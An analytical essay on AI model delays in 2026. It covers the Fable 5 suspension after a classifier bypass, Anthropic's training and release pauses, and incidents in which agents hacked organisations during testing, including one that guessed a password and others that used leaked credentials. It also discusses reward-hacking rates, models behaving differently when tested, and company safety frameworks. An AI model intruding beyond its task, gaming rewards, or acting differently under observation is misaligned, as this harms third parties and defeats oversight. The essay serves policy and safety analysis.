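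The order was an export control from the Commerce Department. US export rules also cover giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country, which counts as a "deemed export". According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone instead of sorting its customers by nationality, as ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) also reports. Sorting them would have been hard because many people reach Claude through another company's software.

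The cause was the bypass Amazon had found, which got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities despite its filters. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written support for its position. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

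The suspension provided little protection. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 and GPT‑5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities. Both stayed on sale. Vetted defenders also lost access to Mythos 5 because the public version's safeguards had a flaw, even though Mythos 5 had no such filter to bypass.

The review produced a stronger filter. On the seventh day of the suspension, Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI #173* that Anthropic could close this kind of hole only by giving up on blocking such requests or by removing much of Fable's ability to code. Anthropic's fix partly supports his argument, because the new classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging.

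### What Anthropic paused in November

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 30 November that press reports summarised in conflicting ways. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, attached six weeks to the release of a model. The Associated Press story carried as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* mentioned only a delay to training. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported both and kept them apart, which is correct. Amodei's own words, as Johnson and others quote them, describe three separate decisions:

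- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. He gave no length for this pause.
- It delayed the full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- It put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main aims were better protection against theft of the weights and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as people intend.

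The six-week delay therefore applies to training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) also quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident prompted it.

Only the release pause is about misuse, and Amodei doesn't say whether the weak classifiers are those for hacking or those for other dangers, such as biological weapons. Anthropic had evidence by then that its older methods missed some misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check in which Claude itself rates the safety of a conversation after each answer. The paper reports that since June the check had revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods hadn't identified. On Fable 5 it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while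 wrongly flagging 1% of harmless conversations. The 78% and 94% figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't account for misuse that both systems miss.

Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Amodei called the delays "costly", though WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced them. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he presents the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

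### When the model itself is the attacker

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists losing control of AI systems and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks as separate risks. A criminal who asks for an exploit is misusing the model. An agent that breaks into a company while doing an honest user's task is acting without authority. Both need hacking skill, but the remedies differ. Filtering out malicious requests and vetting customers don't help in the second case, because neither the request nor the customer is malicious.

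2026 supplied many examples. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists them by date:

- OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, as OpenAI announced in July.
- Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations.
- Meta's Muse model hacked a company after a misconfigured test gave it access to the internet.
- Google's Gemini got into three companies in May, by guessing a password in one case and using credentials from a public repository in the other two.

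Only the developers or a contractor were using these models at the time, so delaying a public launch would have prevented none of the break-ins. The delays that matter for this risk are those inside the company, such as Anthropic's limit on the internal use of one model. A launch delay adds protection only against the same behaviour when customers use the model.

OpenAI stopped a launch on these grounds on 28 September, when it halted the rollout of GPT‑6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. It said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Fifty days later, it published the system card for GPT‑6.2. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes what the company now tests for, including whether agents get round explicit denials, attack systems outside their task, or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents.

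Deciding when to end such a delay is hard because a model may notice that it is being tested. OpenAI was surprised to find that models that often reason about what a test is meant to measure respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. Test results can therefore make a model look either better or worse than it is.

Independent measurements suggest that developers don't apply one standard to this problem. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from the safety company Gray Swan on reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. GPT‑6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Cheating on a task is much less serious than hacking a company. But if OpenAI is right to hold back a model that oversteps,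 the models that most needed a delay may be ones that other companies already sell.

Amodei's near-term fears are also mainly about this risk. According to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*, he wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

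### What the companies' own rules require

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model reaches the High threshold if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can write working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal.

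OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it must also have them during development, and the 2025 version of the framework required it to halt further development until it had worked out what safeguards that level needs. Neither rating prevents OpenAI from selling a model, so it could rate Astra Critical and release it a few weeks later. An internal advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide.

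The rating is partly a judgement. OpenAI delayed Astra because it couldn't rule out a Critical rating, not because the model had passed a particular test. Astra failed against the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges. When a company can't measure a skill well, it is cautious to act as if the model has any level of skill that can't be ruled out, but the decision then depends heavily on the judgement of the people assessing the model.

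The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set no formal cyber threshold. It listed cyber operations as a capability to keep investigating, and Anthropic said it would consider tiered access or phased release for models that were very good at them. Anthropic did roughly that with Mythos Preview, apparently by choice rather than under a rule. Version 3 followed in February 2026, and Anthropic says its first Risk Report under that version focuses on a small number of the most salient catastrophic risks.

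The policy as a whole has also become less binding. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* described the original pledge as a promise not to release models above certain capability levels until the company had strong enough safety measures. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 without first defining the next safety level as fully as it had promised in 2023. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that it did define thresholds for that level. TBPN Digest's *anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026), a secondhand account, reports that version 3 essentially lets Anthropic release a model it classes as dangerous if competitors have already released comparably risky ones.

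OpenAI's framework has a similar clause, which lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly. Under clauses like these, a company promises little more than not to be the first to release such a system without those safeguards, and the least careful developer can cause the others to weaken their requirements.

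### Who decides

Every voluntary delay involves a conflict of interest, because the company deciding whether its model is too dangerous also earns money from selling it. Prothom Alo pointed out in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and that each new capability helped to justify their valuations. A company can also gain from a delay, since announcing that a model is too dangerous to release is good advertising for it.

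Amodei accepts that self-regulation isn't enough. In June he proposed regulating frontier models as the US regulates aircraft, with compulsory technical testing. In November he added that regulators should be able to block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, according to Diario TI, though he proposed no specific thresholds. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that required tests and audits would be effective, because the large developers already test their models and a company could write a risk report that satisfies the law without changing what it does.

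*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects stopping AI development altogether, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei never explains why he believes this, or how Anthropic would find out if it was wrong.

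The Fable 5 suspension is the only delay in 2026 that an outsider imposed, and it reflects badly on current outside control. The government used a law that sorts people by nationality, which has almost nothing to do with who would misuse a coding model. A licensing body with technical staff and published criteria might have done better, but at the time the US had none with the power to block a release.

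### GPT‑5.5 and the missing catastrophe

Some sceptics think Anthropic's caution over Mythos Preview was unnecessary. Epoch AI reports their argument that OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of security tests and was released without causing a cyber catastrophe.

The first half of the argument is only partly right. Several of the tests used for the comparison were close to their maximum score, so they couldn't show a large difference. Some testers also had an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT‑5.5. The version that Glasswing's members received was much better at building exploits, but nobody has shown a clear gap in finding flaws. The sceptics' case is therefore reasonably good for discovery but weak for exploitation, which is the skill that made Mythos Preview unusual.

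OpenAI also didn't release GPT‑5.5's full cyber capability to the public. The standard version refused to write exploits, so the quiet weeks after its launch are evidence about a strong model with safeguards, but hardly any evidence about the same model without them.

A short period without a major attack is strong evidence against predictions of almost immediate disaster, but weak evidence against more moderate worries. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that releasing such a model adds a 10% chance of a major attack within two months or adds no chance at all. After two months without an attack, the probability they give to the 10% risk should fall only from 50% to about 47%. If they had been considering a 90% risk instead, it should fall from 50% to about 9%.

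"Catastrophe" may also be the wrong thing to look for. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic CEO wants AI companies to slow model development* (2026) summarises a threat report that Anthropic published in September, covering misuse of Claude from December 2025 to August 2026. One operation linked to China hit about 50 organisations, and attackers broke into 14 of 42 European targets. These are Anthropic's accounts of selected cases, and the newspaper did not verify them. Anthropic concluded that letting the model work by itself had lowered the cost of attacks without raising the maximum damage they could do. If that continues, the harm from a release will mostly come from an increase in ordinary break-ins, and victims may never learn which model the attacker used or when it was released.

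GPT‑5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview at finding flaws, and no obvious disaster followed in the weeks after it went on sale with refusals in place. Skill at finding flaws was therefore a weak reason, on its own, to withhold a whole model. The case for Anthropic's nine-week delay rests on the exploit results.

### How long the lead lasts

Anthropic wrote in June that it expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months, and that they might release them without safeguards. OpenAI was faster, releasing Astra about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Astra scored 59% on CyScenarioBench, the private test of whole attack operations, where Epoch AI lists a score of 29.2% for Mythos Preview.

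Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular, the test's maker, that scores from different developers were comparable in June, but the test may have changed since. Anthropic's reported score for Mythos 5 rose about ten points, from 36.7% in June to 47.0% in July. Astra's lead over Mythos Preview is three times as large as that change, so the conclusion probably holds.

OpenAI released Astra with safeguards, so it wasn't the danger Anthropic had described. The bigger concern is a model with published weights, or one from a less careful company. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Counting from April 2026, that would put Chinese models at Mythos Preview's level between October 2026 and April 2027. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that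 the leading open-weight model gave a prohibited answer to 44% of 1,849 misuse prompts, while every closed frontier model stayed under 16% and the best two under 1%. The test measures how often models comply with requests for help with attacks, not how skilled they are, but once an open model has the skill, little will stop people from using it.

Anthropic has lost a lead before by delaying a model. In the summer of 2022 it held back the first Claude after finishing it, partly to avoid setting off a race. According to TIME, OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, the race began anyway, and the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei said in 2024 that he suspected the decision was right but "not totally clear-cut".

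Security differs from that case because work done during a delay keeps its value after rivals catch up. A flaw that Mozilla fixed in May is still fixed when an equally capable open model appears the following spring. A delay is worth roughly as much as the patches, filters and monitoring that people finish during it, so it achieves almost nothing if the developer merely waits.

The value of delaying a model also depends on what else is available. In April 2026, no model on sale could build exploits as well as Mythos Preview, so withholding it from the public denied attackers a capability they couldn't get elsewhere. By the end of September, Anthropic was selling Opus 5.5, which matched its best restricted model on the company's own tests, and OpenAI was selling Astra. Withholding another model of the same strength would then have deprived ordinary users of a great deal and denied attackers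 very little beyond what they could get by bypassing the filters on those two. Anthropic's internal research model, which can take over a computer through Chrome after a single click, is a better candidate for delay, as long as no model on sale can do the same.
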